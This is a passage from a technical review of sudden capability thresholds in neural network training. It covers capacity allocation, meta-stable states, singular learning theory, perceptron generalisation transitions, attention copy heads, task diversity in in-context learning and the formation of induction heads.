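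The formula is more accurate within a single model size. At a mixing ratio of 0.2, the 410M model's limit was between 720,000 and 800,000 biographies. Based on that limit, the formula predicts a critical ratio of about 0.3 for the full 1.28 million, and the measured threshold is between 0.3 and 0.4. These runs therefore support the predicted link between frequency and mixing ratio fairly well, but the effect of model size was weaker than the theory predicts. Incomplete training may explain part of this gap, since the theory assumes that a model has reached its best solution.

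### A steep ramp

Gu and colleagues write that the best allocation can change discontinuously. For the power-law case they analyse, the equation above gives something milder:

$$m = \begin{cases} 0 & M \le M_0 \\ M - M_0 & M_0 < M < M_0 + H \\ H & M \ge M_0 + H \end{cases}$$

Past the threshold, every additional bit of capacity goes to the biographies until the model has stored them all. The amount stored rises continuously, with a kink at each end of this range. The paper's theorem on model size is consistent with this. It proves that the best model learns nothing below $M_0$ and everything above $M_0 + H$, but it does not state that there is a jump between the two.

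The ramp can still look like a jump. If $M_0$ is 100 million bits and the biographies hold 15 million bits, a model goes from storing none of them to all of them with a 15% increase in size. Up to 410 million weights, each Pythia size is more than twice the one before, so a plot over these sizes would normally miss the ramp. The same reasoning applies to the collapse between 720,000 and 800,000 biographies. By the formula, adding 11% more biographies raises $M_0$ by nearly 9%, which for the 410M model is about 70 million bits, or about twice the width of the whole ramp.

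The 70M results, on the other hand, are too gradual for this theory. If the ramp starts at a mixing ratio of 0.25, recall should be complete by about 0.28, but it was only 58% at 0.45. These runs all stopped at 32 billion tokens, and with more training the 70M model reached 40% recall at a ratio of 0.3. So much of the slope in the table probably comes from the limited training time rather than the best allocation.

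A true jump becomes possible if the model must use a fixed amount of capacity before it gains anything. Suppose it needs 1 million bits of machinery for looking up names before it can recall any facts, with $M_0$ still at 100 million. Storing only a few facts is then never worthwhile. The best solution stores none of the biographies until capacity reaches about 113 million bits, then switches directly to storing about 12 million of their 15 million bits. An overhead of 1% of capacity is enough to turn the kink into a first-order transition. It could also create a barrier, since half-built machinery uses capacity without lowering the loss on the biographies. Procedures such as calculating a slope may be closer to this case than separate facts are, because half a procedure may be of little use.

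The theory's capacity limit applies to an average over possible outcomes of training, so it also doesn't determine what happens in individual runs. One of the proofs uses a learner that stores every fact with some probability and otherwise stores none. Such a learner would satisfy the theorem while producing two clusters of runs. The close agreement between the three seeds of the 70M model is evidence that real training is more consistent than this, at least at that size.

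### Whether the models were trapped

If capacity allocation explains the results, a model below the threshold is already in its best state, so it is not meta-stable, and we would expect very long training to fail, as it did.

The steep growth in training time might seem to favour trapping, because the wait for a rare escape grows exponentially with the barrier. But waits also become very long near a threshold that involves no barrier. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analyse a simple linear network in which features compete for a limited number of places. A rare feature can displace a common one when the rare feature's utility, its frequency multiplied by its strength, is greater. From their training equation it follows that it takes over at a rate proportional to the difference between the two utilities. If the two are equal at a mixing ratio of 0.2,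 the wait is proportional to $1/(r-0.2)$:

| Mixing ratio | Wait if only exposures matter | Wait near a threshold at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 2.7 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 12 |
| 0.21 | 3.8 | 60 |
| 0.20 | 4 | never |

Both columns are relative to the wait at a ratio of 0.8. The loss falls all the way in this example, so the old solution is a saddle once the rare feature has the greater utility. A wait that goes to infinity at some ratio eventually outgrows any exponential in $1/r$, so the superexponential growth, even if real, does not favour a barrier over a limit on capacity.

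Changing the noise gives better evidence. On the tilted track at a tilt of 0.1, halving the noise multiplies the mean wait by more than 500. Gu and colleagues varied the batch size fourfold and, separately, the peak step size sixteenfold, at mixing ratios of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the overall trends stayed the same. Smaller batches helped slightly at the two higher ratios, perhaps because they allowed more updates, and the smallest step size slowed learning. Batch size and step size are only rough guides to the noise because the optimiser rescales its steps, but an ordinary escape over a barrier should have been much more sensitive to these changes.

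Gu and colleagues did not test whether the outcome depends on training history. One could take the 410M model that learned most of the biographies at a ratio of 0.4 and continue training it at 0.2. If capacity allocation explains the threshold, the model should gradually forget the biographies as it fits more of the web text, but if two stable states exist at 0.2, it should retain them. All of their runs started from models that had not learned the biographies, with either random weights or a checkpoint trained on general text. For now, their results fit a change in the best solution better than a rare escape from a meta-stable state, though a barrier remains possible.

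### Competition and forgetting in later experiments

The study by Huang and colleagues is the closest 2026 counterpart to the biography experiments, although it uses different tasks. They trained models from the open OLMo family at five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion weights, on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted invented comparison and modular-addition problems into the training text, at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. In modular addition, numbers wrap round after a maximum, like hours on a clock. Larger models learned rarer tasks and could solve unseen examples, while smaller models failed. This supports the view that learning depends on model size and task frequency, but five widely spaced sizes can't show how sharp the thresholds are.

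Huang and colleagues also found that, with the total number of inserted problems fixed, long gaps between insertions left the model with a higher loss on the task. They varied the spacing from one problem in every batch to 100 problems in every hundredth batch. Allocation by frequency alone does not explain this effect. In their linear network, they describe an "update-and-forget loop" in which small models learned some of the rare task at each insertion and lost it before the next. Larger models kept enough to build on.

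They trace the forgetting to interference between updates. In the 1B model, updates from ordinary text were almost unrelated to the direction that would improve the inserted task, with an average similarity below 0.0001 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. In the 20M model, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches. A small model can therefore lose a skill because training keeps reversing its progress, which is different from being unable to cross a barrier. In the linear network, both explanations give the same final outcome, because the skills the small model fails to keep are also the ones its best solution leaves out.

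*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), a single-author paper that has not been peer reviewed, directly challenges capacity allocation. Dong continued training public Pythia models on plain text mixed with passages of repeated tokens, which favour induction heads (copying circuits). In the 70M model, none of 12 runs formed the circuit when these passages made up at most 26% of the batch, while four of five did at 28%. At 20%, using larger batches, and so more tokens in total, did not help. Dong argues that below this threshold a half-formed circuit decays faster than it grows, and that above it the states with and without the circuit are both stable, separated by a barrier.

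Dong's floor behaves differently from the threshold for biographies. It fell only from 27% to about 17% as models grew from 70 to 410 million weights, whereas the capacity formula would predict a nearly tenfold fall. A copying circuit may need little capacity, so a different limit may apply. But 12 failures within a fixed budget do not prove that success is impossible, and Dong derives the two stable states from a simplified model of attention.

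In a small artificial task, Dong did carry out the test of history that is missing for the biographies. Two-layer networks first formed a circuit with the relevant examples at 25% of the data, and then continued with fewer:

| Share of relevant examples afterwards | Networks that kept the circuit |
|---|---|
| 2% or more | 8 of 8 |
| 0.5% | 5 of 8 |
| 0.1% | 2 of 8 |
| None | 0 of 8 |

Forming the circuit from scratch became unreliable over much the same range, between 0.1% and 0.5%. With strong hysteresis, the circuit would survive at shares far too low to create it. But at 0.5%, the waiting times fell into two groups, one of several thousand steps and one of about 100,000, so some runs may have been trapped for a while.

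The choice of the other data mattered too. The floor disappeared when Dong diluted the task with random tokens, which contain nothing to learn, or with data that taught a single copying skill the network soon mastered. It returned when there were 24 such skills, more than the network had attention heads. This agrees with the explanation from Gu and colleagues and from Huang and colleagues that the threshold comes from competition with material the model has not finished learning.

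*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) builds on capacity allocation to predict how data mixtures affect loss. It infers that the capacity used for mathematics and for general knowledge does not grow in proportion to model size. This makes the idea of allocation more useful, but predicting smooth losses does not test whether recall has a threshold.

### How many jumps can make a smooth curve

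If individual facts and skills have thresholds, it may seem surprising that the overall loss falls so smoothly as models grow. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate pieces, which they call quanta, and that training adds them in order of how often they are useful. If the $k$-th piece is useful with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(a+1)}$, and each missing piece costs the same whenever it is needed, a model that has learned the first $n$ has a remaining loss of

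$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(a+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

This is a power law, even though the model learns each piece all at once. With $a = 1$, learning the 100th piece lowers the remaining loss by about 1%, and learning the 10,000th lowers it by 0.01%. A test of that last piece alone would jump from failure to success, while the overall loss would hardly change.

The biographies are a special case because they all appear equally often, so they cross the threshold at nearly the same model size and produce a visible jump. In ordinary text, facts have very different frequencies, and models gradually learn rarer ones as model size increases. Gu and colleagues likewise expect less obvious transitions in mixed collections such as Wikipedia, even if each fact has its own threshold.

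Michaud and colleagues used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into skills. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly followed a power law with an exponent that matched the scaling of the loss. The quantisation model assumes that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. If frequencies fall as $k^{-1.5}$, the loss should fall with an exponent of 0.5 in model size but only 0.33 in training time. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantisation model predicts the exponent for size well but usually underestimates the one for training time. Its alternative, the Domino model, makes the two exponents equal, which seems closer to published results. Both models fail when frequencies fall as $1/k$, because they then predict an exponent of zero for model size.

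Barriers can produce a power law as well. In the trap model of *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), a network must escape a series of traps, and the heights of the barriers follow an exponential distribution. If the average height is $b$ and the strength of the noise is $D$, the chance that an escape takes longer than time $t$ is

$$P(T>t) = P(\Delta U > D\ln t) = t^{-D/b}$$

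With $D/b = 0.5$, 10% of such barriers would remain uncrossed after 100 time units and 1% after 10,000. The total would improve smoothly even though each escape was sudden. A smooth scaling law is therefore equally compatible with rare escapes and with a capacity limit that determines which skills are worth learning.

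## Looking for thresholds in the amount and variety of data

A model can cross a threshold when its training set grows, even if the model's size and the data mixture stay the same. A rough rule may be the best choice when there are few examples, but a more exact rule can be worth its extra complexity when there are many. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, gives a formula for the number of examples at which the more exact rule becomes preferable.

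### Which solution the data favour

In Bayesian statistics, every setting of the weights starts with some probability, which the training examples raise or lower. After $n$ examples, the probability of a setting with average loss $L$ has been multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{-nL}$. A solution is a region of similar settings, so its total probability depends on how low the loss gets in that region and how many settings come close to that minimum.

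With $n$ examples, only settings within about $1/n$ of the lowest loss still count for much. If the loss rises with the square of the distance in some direction, the width of the strip that counts shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. If it rises with the fourth power, the valley floor is flatter and the width shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. Multiplying the widths over all directions gives a volume proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ measures the complexity of the solution. The negative logarithm of $e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$ is the free energy:

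$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

The solution with the lower free energy is the more probable one. Suppose that an exact solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a rough one, but a complexity 5 higher. The exact solution gains $0.01n$ from its better fit and loses $5\ln n$ for its complexity:

| Examples | Gain from better fit | Cost of complexity | Probability of the exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
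| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | practically zero |
| 3,500 | 35.0 | 40.8 | 0.3% |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 99.9% |

The probability rises from 10% to 90% between about 3,920 and 4,420 examples, although each solution's loss stays the same. If the loss gap were 0.001, the switch would come at about 54,500 examples. The formula leaves out terms that don't grow with $n$, so it can't locate a switch exactly. For example, a constant difference of 5 in favour of the rough solution would move the switch from 4,170 to about 4,730.

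The formula describes which solution is preferred, not when training reaches it. A network trained on 5,000 examples may still be in the rough solution. Repeating the old examples gives the network more time to reach the exact solution, but it does not increase $n$, so the preferred solution stays the same.

### A student that should know better

The binary perceptron shows how far apart these two thresholds can be. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. In the binary version, every input and weight is +1 or −1. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random examples, and the task is to find weights for a second perceptron, the student, that give the same labels. The student has the same form as the teacher, so a perfect solution always exists.

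In 1990, Györgyi reported a sudden transition to perfect generalisation in this problem. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) that the perfect state coexists with a meta-stable one over a range of training-set sizes.

The calculation is short if training is very noisy. As *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* explains, one order parameter is then enough. It is the overlap $R$, the share of weights on which student and teacher agree minus the share on which they differ. A student with overlap $R$ mislabels a share $\arccos(R)/\pi$ of new examples. The free energy per weight sets these errors against the number of students that have this overlap:

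$$f(R) = \frac{a}{\pi}\arccos R \;-\; s(R), \qquad s(R) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p), \quad p=\frac{1+R}{2}$$

Here $a$ is the number of examples per weight divided by the strength of the noise, and $s(R)$ is the logarithm of the number of such students, per weight. The perfect student makes no errors and there is only one of it, so its free energy is always zero. Working out the rest of the curve gives:

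| $a$ | Errors in the poor state | Free energy of the poor state | Top of the hump before the perfect state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | −0.062 | 0.040 |
| 1.7 | 30% | 0.001 | 0.056 |
| 1.9 | 26% | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 2.1 | no poor state left | | |

The perfect student becomes the preferred state at $a = 1.70$, but the poor state is then meta-stable until it disappears at the spinodal point, $a = 2.08$. At $a = 1.9$, the barrier between them is 0.018 per weight, so it grows in proportion to the number of weights. The exponential factor in the waiting time is about 6 for 100 weights and about 57 million for 1,000.

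Without noise, counting the students that still fit the data also shows why the perfect solution arrives so abruptly. With 100 weights, there are about $2.5\times10^{17}$ possible students with exactly 85 weights right, and each agrees with the teacher on roughly 75% of examples. We would expect about 50,000 of them to fit every label after 100 random examples, but only 0.02 after 150. A student with a single wrong weight still mislabels about 6% of examples, so 125 examples will almost certainly rule it out. There is therefore no series of steadily better students leading up to the teacher.

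The average number of wrong students that still fit the training data can mislead, because a few unusual training sets leave a very large number of them. In *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, Lyuu and Rivin showed that this average grows exponentially with network size up to 1.448 examples per weight and shrinks towards zero above that. For a typical training set, the wrong students disappear earlier, at about 1.245 examples per weight according to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025). That figure comes from the replica method, a statistical physics technique that is not rigorous. Baum and Lyuu proved a transition of this kind in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, but for 2.0821 examples per weight.

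The amount of data at which the poor state disappears is less certain than the amount at which it stops being dominant. *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations* (Arai, Ohzeki and Tanaka, 2021) puts the switch at 1.245 examples per weight and, under the simplest version of the replica method, the end of the poor state at 1.492. That version treats all good students as one group of similar solutions. Past the switch, it gives the poor state a negative entropy, which would mean fewer than one student, so the assumption has failed. Arai and colleagues report that a correction allowing for separate groups moves the end to 1.628. Sporre, in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used the same kind of correction and got 1.67, noting that it disagreed with earlier estimates. The often-quoted 1.49 is therefore probably too low. For a network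 with 1,000 weights, the teacher becomes the only solution at about 1,245 examples, while the poor state lasts until roughly 1,630 to 1,670.

According to Arai and colleagues, simulated annealing, which starts with strong noise and slowly reduces it, easily gets stuck in a meta-stable state of this problem. *The Dynamics of a Genetic Algorithm for a Simple Learning Problem* also notes that a search may miss the teacher's weights even when no others fit the data. But Arai and colleagues also describe rare, dense clusters of solutions that special algorithms can reach and that generalise better than typical solutions. So neither the number of solutions nor the typical landscape fully determines what a given algorithm will find.

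The error can drop suddenly in networks with continuous weights, which language models have, as well as in the perceptron with binary weights. *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* (Schwarze and Hertz, 1993) studied networks with continuous weights that combine the votes of many hidden units. It found first-order transitions, in which the error dropped discontinuously once the number of examples was in proportion to the number of weights. For smooth networks with continuous weights, however, Sompolinsky and his co-authors found that the error eventually falls gradually, in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

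### One attention head learns to copy

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) brings this kind of analysis closer to language models by studying a copy head, which lets each position read the token before it and is the first part of an induction head. Each input is a sequence of 25 random tokens from a vocabulary of five, and the correct output at each position is the previous token, or the last token in the sequence for the first position. A single layer with one attention head must learn this from $P$ training sequences.

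They describe the attention pattern with two order parameters. One measures how evenly the head spreads its attention over the whole sequence, and the other measures how strongly it favours the previous token:

$$G = \hat c_1\,\frac{\mathbf{1}}{L} + \hat c_G\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt{L}}$$

$G$ is the table of attention weights, $L$ is the sequence length, $\mathbf{1}$ is a table filled with ones, and $G^*$ is the ideal copying pattern. Attention spread evenly over the sequence gives the model the frequency of each token but not the order of the tokens. Lavie and colleagues used the probabilities of the weights to derive a free energy, which they call the action, for each pair of values.

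Most language models use softmax attention, which turns a head's scores into shares that add up to one. More attention on the previous token then means less on the others, which leaves a single order parameter. Let $\rho$ be the attention on the previous token divided by the attention on any other token. In their formula, the penalty for moving away from even attention is proportional to $(\ln \rho)^2$. The benefit is a better fit to the training data, and it is approximately proportional to the number of sequences. It grows roughly with the square of the attention on the previous token, then levels off.

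A head that attends only slightly more to the previous token therefore incurs the penalty and gains little. This creates two competing minima, one close to even attention and one with a clear copying pattern. As $P$ increases, the second deepens, and at about 300 sequences it becomes deeper than the first. The best value of the order parameter then jumps and the loss itself drops discontinuously, so the scoring rule isn't the cause. Lavie and colleagues describe the copying pattern as beginning to appear at 300 sequences and as sharp at 800, so the skill is still incomplete when the jump occurs.

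For long sequences, the amount of data at the switch grows as

$$P^* \sim L\,(\ln L)^2$$

Linear attention, which omits softmax, requires data in proportion to $L^{3/2}V^{1/2}$ to learn the same skill, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. Lavie and colleagues describe softmax as an improvement by a factor of about $\sqrt{LV}$, which ignores the logarithm. At the lengths they focus on, the logarithm cancels most of that advantage. At 25 tokens, the two thresholds are close, at about 300 and 322 sequences, and going from 25 to 100 tokens multiplies both expressions by about 8. The difference becomes noticeable only for longer sequences. Going from 25 to 1,000 tokens multiplies the softmax expression by 184 and the linear one by 253.

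The way the skill arrives differs more clearly. With linear attention, the head at first contributes nothing. It then starts to spread attention evenly over the sequence, in a pattern that grows continuously from zero, which makes this a second-order transition. The theory predicts that this starts at about 23 sequences. The description of the experiments gives about 100, but an appendix shows the attention pattern leaving zero at around 20, which fits the theory better. Copying then takes over gradually, with no second transition. One mathematical operation inside the head therefore determines whether the same skill, learned from the same data, appears with a jump.

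Lavie and colleagues checked this by training ten models at each of 14 training-set sizes from 1 to 800. They trained first with Adam, a standard optimiser, and then with a method that adds noise to each step and, given enough time, samples solutions according to their Bayesian probability. The results from both methods agreed closely with the theory.

Every softmax run reached the global minimum, so the experiments show no model trapped in the worse state at the softmax transition. The linear-attention runs, whose transition is continuous, did get stuck in some cases. They split into two clusters by loss, and Lavie and colleagues left the worse cluster out of their main results for Adam. Ten successes out of ten softmax runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, and with more seeds, a few runs close to the switch might have behaved differently. As they stand, the softmax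 results are evidence that the best solution changes without models getting trapped in the worse one.

A barrier in the action also need not be a barrier for training. The action depends only on the attention pattern, after averaging over everything else in the network, while an optimiser moves through all the weights. Lavie and colleagues point out that their training paths don't follow the slope of the action. To find hysteresis, someone would have to train a model on 400 sequences until it copies, then continue with 200 and see whether it stops. (They also argue that a first-order transition gives no advance signal, which is a question about forecasting.)

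The network that Lavie and colleagues study has one layer and one head, and it learns from uniformly random tokens with the correct answers supplied. Their derivation also assumes a very wide network and strong regularisation. A language model learns to copy only if copying helps it predict ordinary text, and a copy head helps only when another head in a later layer uses the result. Lavie and colleagues leave open whether adding a second layer would change the kind of transition.

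### How many different tasks a model needs

A large training set may contain many examples of a few tasks or a few examples each of many tasks. This difference matters for in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. It could recognise a task from training or use a general method that also works on new tasks.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues found a way to tell the two apart in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each of their tasks is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The prompt contains up to 16 pairs, each with eight inputs $x$ and a target $y = w\cdot x$ plus noise, and the model has to predict each target from the pairs before it. For pretraining, they drew a fixed pool of $M$ tasks and took every hidden list from that pool, with new inputs and noise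 each time.

They then compared the model's predictions with two ideal methods. A perfect memoriser knows all $M$ tasks and averages them, giving task $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2\right)$$

With a noise variance of $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, a task whose squared errors add up to 2 gets about 400 times the weight of one whose errors add up to 5. This method is the best possible for tasks from the pool but does badly on new ones. The other method, ridge regression, ignores the pool and estimates $w$ from the prompt alone, shrinking the estimate slightly towards zero. It is the best possible method for new tasks.

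The main model was an eight-layer transformer trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, it performed like the memoriser, doing very well on known tasks and poorly on new ones. With larger pools, its performance moved gradually towards that of ridge regression. On tasks halfway between two known ones, the model did no better than the memoriser with 32 tasks in the pool, did better than the memoriser but not as well as ridge regression with 1,024, and matched ridge regression with 32,768.

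Measured by performance, this crossover is smooth and spans a more than hundredfold increase in the number of tasks. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues report, between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), is where the effect of more training changes. They kept the pool of tasks fixed and trained the model on two or four times as many sequences. For pools somewhat below the threshold, this moved the model closer to the memoriser and further from ridge regression, while above the threshold it moved the model closer to ridge regression.

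If this continued, the curve would keep getting steeper around a fixed point and become a sharp transition with unlimited sequences per task. Physicists often locate phase transitions similarly, by comparing systems of increasing size. But Raventós and colleagues measured only a crossover that sharpens with more data. The sharp transition is an inference from that trend, and a fourfold range is short for an extrapolation to infinity.

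As with the rare biographies, undertraining is an alternative explanation, since a larger pool means fewer examples of each task. Raventós and colleagues tested this with a smaller model, whose threshold is between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. When trained on small pools, the model first approached ridge regression and later turned towards the memoriser. It turned later for larger pools, roughly in proportion to $M^{0.47}$, so quadrupling the pool should about double the number of steps before the turn. But for pools above $2^{10}$ tasks, the model did not turn within two million steps, four times the original training length. This makes it less likely that larger pools merely delay the turn, although the falling step size could also have prevented a late turn.

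The threshold is unexpectedly higher for the larger model. The main model has about eight times as many weights as the small one (roughly 1.6 million against 0.2 million, by the usual count for this architecture), and its threshold is also about eight times as high. A larger model can memorise more tasks, so it may need more variety before it generalises. With a pool of $2^{13}$ tasks, more training would push the small model towards the general method and the large one away from it. But capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because widening the main model did not change its threshold. The models also did better on new tasks than a memoriser whose stored tasks were deliberately blurred, so they had not just stored the pool imprecisely. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made performance worse.

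Above the threshold, the memoriser would have a slightly lower training loss than the trained models do, and additional training can take a model further from the memoriser even though this raises its training loss. If a barrier keeps the model there, the useful general method is the meta-stable state and memorising is the state with lower loss, which is the opposite of the usual account of capability jumps. Raventós and colleagues did find large rises in loss on the straight line between the weights of models trained on fewer than $2^{13}$ tasks and those of models trained on unlimited tasks, but a curved path between the same weights may avoid these rises.

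### An exact theory without a second basin

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solved a simplified version of this problem. Their model has a single layer of linear attention, with some of its weights fixed at zero. The key quantity is $\kappa$, the number of pretraining tasks divided by the number of dimensions of each task. They measured generalisation by the error on new tasks minus the error on tasks from the pool. With very long prompts and even more pretraining sequences, this difference becomes

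$$g = \begin{cases} (1-\kappa)\left(1+\dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c\right) & \kappa<1 \\ 0 & \kappa>1 \end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the noise variance and $c$ is a constant that relates the amount of pretraining data to the length of the prompts. With little noise, the second factor is close to one. In 100 dimensions, a pool of 50 tasks then gives a difference of about 0.5, a pool of 90 gives about 0.1, and any pool of more than 100 gives none. This makes sense geometrically, as 50 random tasks leave half of the directions in the space uncovered and 100 cover them all.

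In what Lu and colleagues call a phase transition, the difference reaches zero continuously at $\kappa = 1$, with a kink but no jump. The kink exists only in the limit; with prompts of ordinary length, the difference shrinks smoothly and, for large pools, in proportion to $1/\kappa$. Lu and colleagues state that parts of the derivation are plausible but not rigorous, though simulations agree with the formulas.

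The threshold in this model cannot come from training getting trapped, because the training problem is a ridge regression with only one minimum. A threshold in task variety can therefore occur without meta-stable states, though deeper networks that can also memorise may still have them.

Ordinary transformers, with softmax attention and several layers, behaved similarly in Lu and colleagues' experiments. When plotted against $\kappa$, the results for tasks with 20, 40 and 80 dimensions followed nearly the same curve, and the difference approached zero somewhat below $\kappa = 1$.

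This fits a finding by Raventós and colleagues, who doubled the number of dimensions from 8 to 16 and then to 32 and saw the threshold roughly double each time. But their threshold of $2^{14}$ tasks in eight dimensions is about 2,000 tasks per dimension, compared with about one in the theory. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Lu and colleagues locate the point where the advantage on known tasks runs out or starts to fall sharply, while Raventós and colleagues locate the point where more training stops favouring memorisation. Their model had already begun to leave the memoriser's curve at about eight tasks per dimension. The theory explains why the required variety grows in proportion to the dimension, but it doesn't predict the threshold that Raventós and colleagues measured.

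The same theory contains a threshold in the amount of data that could easily pass for a capability jump. Let $\tau$ be the number of pretraining sequences divided by the square of the dimension, which is about the number of adjustable weights. For long prompts, unlimited tasks and no penalty on large weights, the error on new tasks is

$$e = \begin{cases} 1-\tau+\dfrac{\rho}{1-\tau} & \tau<1 \\[2mm] \dfrac{\rho\,\tau}{\tau-1} & \tau>1 \end{cases}$$

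With a noise variance of 0.01, this gives:

| Sequences per weight, $\tau$ | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1.10 | 0.11 |
| 2.00 | 0.02 |

Close to $\tau = 1$, the model can only just fit every training sequence, including the noise, and needs extreme weights to do so. Slightly more data then cuts the error by about 90%, so a researcher who measured only $\tau = 1.01$ and $\tau = 1.10$ would see a large improvement from 9% more data, even though the problem still has only one solution. A penalty on large weights reduces the peak in error. Lu and colleagues also found such a peak in nonlinear transformers, but they doubt that it occurs when a model sees fresh data at every step, as large language models mostly do.

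The variety of tasks in natural text is hard to measure because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody has a clear way to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them. They leave open how far their result applies to language. The experiments with invented problems in OLMo's training text changed how often a task appeared, not how many distinct tasks there were. A direct test could insert a family of invented tasks into ordinary pretraining text, keep the total number of inserted examples fixed and vary only the number of tasks they come from. The model would then be tested on tasks from the same family that it had never seen. Repeating the experiment with more examples per task would show whether the crossover sharpens as it does in regression.

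## Following one training run through the jump

Two models can reach the same final score even if one improved for most of its training and the other only in the last few thousand steps. To see the difference, researchers have to save the model at many points during a run and compare it before, during and after the jump.

### What to record

The checkpoints need to be close together, because any change that fits between two of them looks instantaneous. Each Pythia run has 154 public checkpoints: one at the start, one at each power of two up to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. A skill that grew steadily over one billion tokens could seem to arrive all at once. A researcher who has saved the optimiser's state can rerun training from the checkpoint before a jump,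 saving the model every few steps.

At each checkpoint, the researcher needs to measure the loss on the skill itself as well as the overall loss. This is difficult if nobody knows which skill to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method called POLCA, which tracks the loss on individual examples and groups examples whose losses change together. The groups can reveal a concept that the model learned abruptly while the overall loss curve stayed smooth.

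The researcher also needs an order parameter from inside the model. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) measured "induction strength" in a small network that had to pick the correct label from its prompt. Induction strength is the attention a head puts on the correct label minus the attention it puts on the wrong one, so a head that puts 0.7 on the correct label and 0.1 on the wrong one scores 0.6. The loss dropped suddenly when heads with high scores formed.

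Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so the last requirement is an intervention. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) explains activation patching with a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. The researcher saves the output of one attention head while the model reads the first sentence and inserts it while the model reads the second. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that head's output was enough to change the answer. Ablation removes a head to test whether the model can do without it. On a finished model, both tests show only how that model works now. To find out whether a structure caused a skill to develop, researchers have to promote or suppress the structure during training.

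### Induction heads

The formation of induction heads is the best-studied jump in ordinary language model training. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and removed single attention heads more than 50,000 times.

The circuit needs two layers because its second attention head uses the output of its first. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. The first head, a previous-token head in an early layer, has marked "Dursley" as a word that follows "Mrs". The second, the induction head, attends from the new "Mrs" to the token with that mark and makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. This works for any pair of tokens, even in random text.

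Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. The gap was less than 0.15 until the models had read about 2.5 billion tokens, and reached about 0.4 by 5 billion. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as near the start. Afterwards the gap hardly changed, and it was similar for models of very different sizes. One-layer models never developed much of a gap.

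Induction heads formed in the same period. Olsson and colleagues found them by giving the models a repeated sequence of random tokens and checking which heads attended to the token that had followed the current token when it last appeared.

The overall loss falls faster for a while at this point, then more slowly again. This makes a visible bump in the curve, but the bump is not a barrier, because the loss does not rise. Some individual tokens do become harder to predict. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text.

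To test the cause, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of both parts. Each token normally has a key, a list of numbers that a head compares with what it is looking for. In the "smeared key" models, the key at position $j$ also contains some of the key before it:

$$k_j \;\to\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets $\sigma(\alpha)$ between 0 and 1 for each head. A head can now find a token by what came before it, without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned it sooner. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads after training took away almost all of the benefit from earlier text.

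The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each and did no ablations on the full-scale ones. They also point out that the models might have learned a more general ability at that moment, such as combining the work of several layers, which then made both induction heads and other circuits possible.

The timing suggests that these models did not change through a rare, random escape over a barrier. If five runs had memoryless waits with the same mean, there would be less than a 1% chance that the slowest took no more than twice as long as the fastest. Yet models of many sizes went through the change between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. An escape over a barrier is still possible, because all the models might first need a long, predictable period of preparation, followed by a short random wait.

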